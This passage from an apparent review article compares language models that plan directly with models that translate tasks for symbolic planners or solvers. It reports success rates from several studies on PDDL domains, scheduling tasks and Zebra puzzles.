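| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 |
| Floortile (robots painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 |
| Miconic (a lift carrying passengers) | 45 | 36 |
| Rovers (planetary rovers collecting samples) | 31 | 16 |
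| Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze) | 22 | 15 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 |

The model did best in domains where a simple routine works every time. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. A general planner has no such routine and has to search. Choosing the better of the two for each domain after seeing the results would have solved 279 tasks, far more than either solved alone.

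### What a plan costs and guarantees

The planners ran on a single processor core and usually finished in seconds when they succeeded, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. For a company that needs thousands of plans in one domain, that difference could easily outweigh a slightly higher success rate.

Using the model's knowledge takes less computation if the routine is written once as code. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue for this kind of design, in which a language model helps build a symbolic solver for a whole family of problems and then plays no part in solving them. DeepSeek-R1's plans solved 44% of the 360 tasks, while the heuristics it wrote for the earlier study by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp solved 52% of 720 tasks from the same competition track. The comparison is rough because the tasks were not identical. The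 heuristics also took much less computation to use.

A model's plan is as certain to be valid as a planner's once VAL has accepted it. But only a complete planner can establish that no plan exists.

Plan length is another difference. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, 2026) found that reasoning models stayed very close to the shortest possible plans in Blocksworld and beat LAMA on complicated goals. LAMA accepts any valid plan, so this was not a test against planners that look for the shortest one. Gemini also tends to put every block on the table, which can waste moves because some blocks may already be in the right place. A model may often find the shortest plan, but a planner such as LeanPlan can also prove that its plan is the shortest.

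### When translating for a planner still helps

In Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, the task was already written in PDDL. If a task is given in ordinary language, a model can either plan directly or translate the task for a planner. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues tested the same models both ways in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025). In the planner version, the model writes the PDDL, a planner solves it, and the model revises the PDDL up to four times using error logs. The table gives success rates in percent.

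| Task | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, planner | Gemini 3 Flash, direct | Gemini 3 Flash, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocksworld, obscured names | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, obscured names | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
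| Trip planning | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on the first four tasks but made no difference to Gemini's, which were already almost as good as they could be. It also didn't help with scheduling. La Malfa and colleagues point out that scheduling mostly involves satisfying constraints, while PDDL is better suited to long sequences of actions.

The trip planning scores have another explanation. The benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini count it only in the city of departure. GPT-5.4 may well do the same. A planner can't correct this interpretation because it works from the model's translation.

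These scores are less reliable than VAL's checks. GPT-5 mini judged whether each plan matched the reference answer. When it judged the same results again, the success rate changed by as much as 12 points, which is still too little to explain the jump from 7% to 100%.

Translating a problem for a planner can also lower a model's success rate. In Sokoban puzzles with corridors of 90 to 100 squares, using the planner raised GPT-5's success rate from 34% to 40%, but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. The two Gemini models were evidently better at solving these puzzles than at describing them in PDDL.

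Smaller models have more to gain from working with a planner. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to translate tasks for the planner Fast Downward. Together, the model and planner solved 78.0% of logistics tasks and 87.3% of Blocksworld tasks with obscured names, while Claude 4.6, planning directly, solved 56.1% and 60.5%.

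The comparison favors the small model, which had both a planner and special training on logistics tasks. An attempt also counts as a success whenever the planner solves the translated problem, even if the translation has changed the task. But on the study's wider benchmark, the plans agreed with the reference plans about as often as the planner succeeded, so this rule probably didn't inflate the scores much.

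### Larger problems and longer translations

Problem size affects direct planning more than translation. A model that plans directly has to search through possible states, whose number grows exponentially with the number of objects. Translating the task only requires listing the facts, and their number grows much more slowly.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, tested this on Blocksworld tasks with 5 to 100 blocks. With 30 blocks, all three models solved 20% or fewer of the tasks when planning directly. As a formalizer, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older open model, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks, then fell to 30% at 100. It rose to 100% when the harness gave it one sentence at a time.

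The 100% scores measure whether each translation matched the correct PDDL file, not whether a planner solved the task. Jiang, Huang and colleagues chose this measure because the planner ran out of time on the larger tasks. In this set of tasks, a correct file guarantees that a solution exists, but not that a planner will find it in time.

The direct results also seem to conflict with those of Corrêa and colleagues, where Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of 45 Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The two studies used different models, and Corrêa and colleagues supplied the task in PDDL with examples and a checklist. Whichever of these differences matters most, a limit of 30 blocks in one setup doesn't apply to every model and prompt.

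Translation can fail when a short description stands for a huge problem. A person can say in one sentence that a warehouse has 10,000 carts and that the even-numbered ones are in the first hall, but the PDDL file needs a separate line for nearly every cart. On a sandwich-making task, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 80% of the files correctly when there were 300 children, but couldn't finish them when there were 1,000.

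Jiang, Huang and colleagues therefore had the model write a short Python program that generates the PDDL file. The model encodes the pattern in the program, running the program writes out the facts, and the planner searches for a plan. On their benchmark of such tasks, with up to 100 objects of the main type, the best models made no errors at any size with this method, and the amount of reasoning stayed about the same as the problems grew.

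Winikoff's *LLM-Symbolic Systems* argues for symbolic parts because language models alone don't perform well enough. GPT-5 and Gemini have quickly weakened that argument for planning from PDDL. Winikoff's evidence comes from models that are now old and from customer service, where the difficulty is following a policy rather than finding a long sequence of actions. The case for symbolic parts is stronger when someone needs a proof that no plan exists, thousands of plans produced with little compute, or good results from a small model.

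### When solvers help with puzzles

A Zebra puzzle describes a row of houses and asks who lives where, with clues such as "the Norwegian lives next to the blue house". Each house has a different color, owner, pet and so on. With *H* houses and *F* such features, the number of possible arrangements is

```
(H!)^F
```

A puzzle with two houses and two features has four possible arrangements, and one with six houses and six features has about 10^17. A solver can try a value, find a contradiction and go back, as often as necessary. A model that reasons in words has to do the same in text and keep track of every assumption.

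*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compared GPT-4o reasoning in words with GPT-4o writing a Python program that stated the problem for a solver library. In one version, the prompt also included a worked example in which each sentence became one line of code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Reasoning in words | Solver, no example | Solver, with example |
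|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, asked backwards | 90.3 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| School mathematics, large numbers | 69.1 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| Easy Zebra puzzles | 77.9 | 69.7 | 96.4 |
| Hard Zebra puzzles | 8.9 | 26.5 | 62.1 |

The solver helped most on the hard puzzles, where the clues are explicit but the search is long. On school mathematics it helped only when the numbers were large. The worked example mattered about as much as the solver. Without the example, GPT-4o tended to write out its own procedure instead of stating the constraints, and it did worse on easy puzzles than when it reasoned in words.

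Using the solver greatly reduced accuracy on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions that require several facts. GPT-4o answered 81.8% correctly in words but only 27.4% by writing Prolog, a logic programming language. The questions rely on unstated facts that people fill in without noticing, such as that a metal spoon conducts heat, but a solver can use only the facts in the program.

CodeLlama, with 13 billion parameters, solved 20.0% of the hard puzzles when given a solver and an example, while GPT-4o solved 8.9% without a solver. In this case, the arrangement mattered more than model size.

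GPT-4o came out in 2024 and writes no long reasoning before it answers. The November 2026 study by Amonkar and colleagues used newer reasoning models, which often solved the problem while they were supposed to be translating it, so each model's own answer can be compared with the program's answer to the same problem. Among the complete answers the researchers could check, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own answer was wrong 2% of the time, Qwen3.8-27B's 11% and GPT-OSS-120B's 13%.

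When a program searched independently, it gave the same answer as the model's reasoning in 88% of 1,174 cases. The programs corrected about 27 of the model's 84 wrong answers. When the model was right, the program was also right at least 93% of the time. Unless the true figure is above about 97%, the programs introduced more errors than they corrected.

The solver therefore probably added little to average accuracy for these models and problem sizes. Larger problems remained difficult for the combination too. From the smallest third of the problems to the largest, the programs' accuracy fell from 90% to 78% on Zebra puzzles and from 70% to 51% on meeting planning. The models also used nearly eight times as many tokens on the largest Zebra puzzles as on the smallest, before the solver started.
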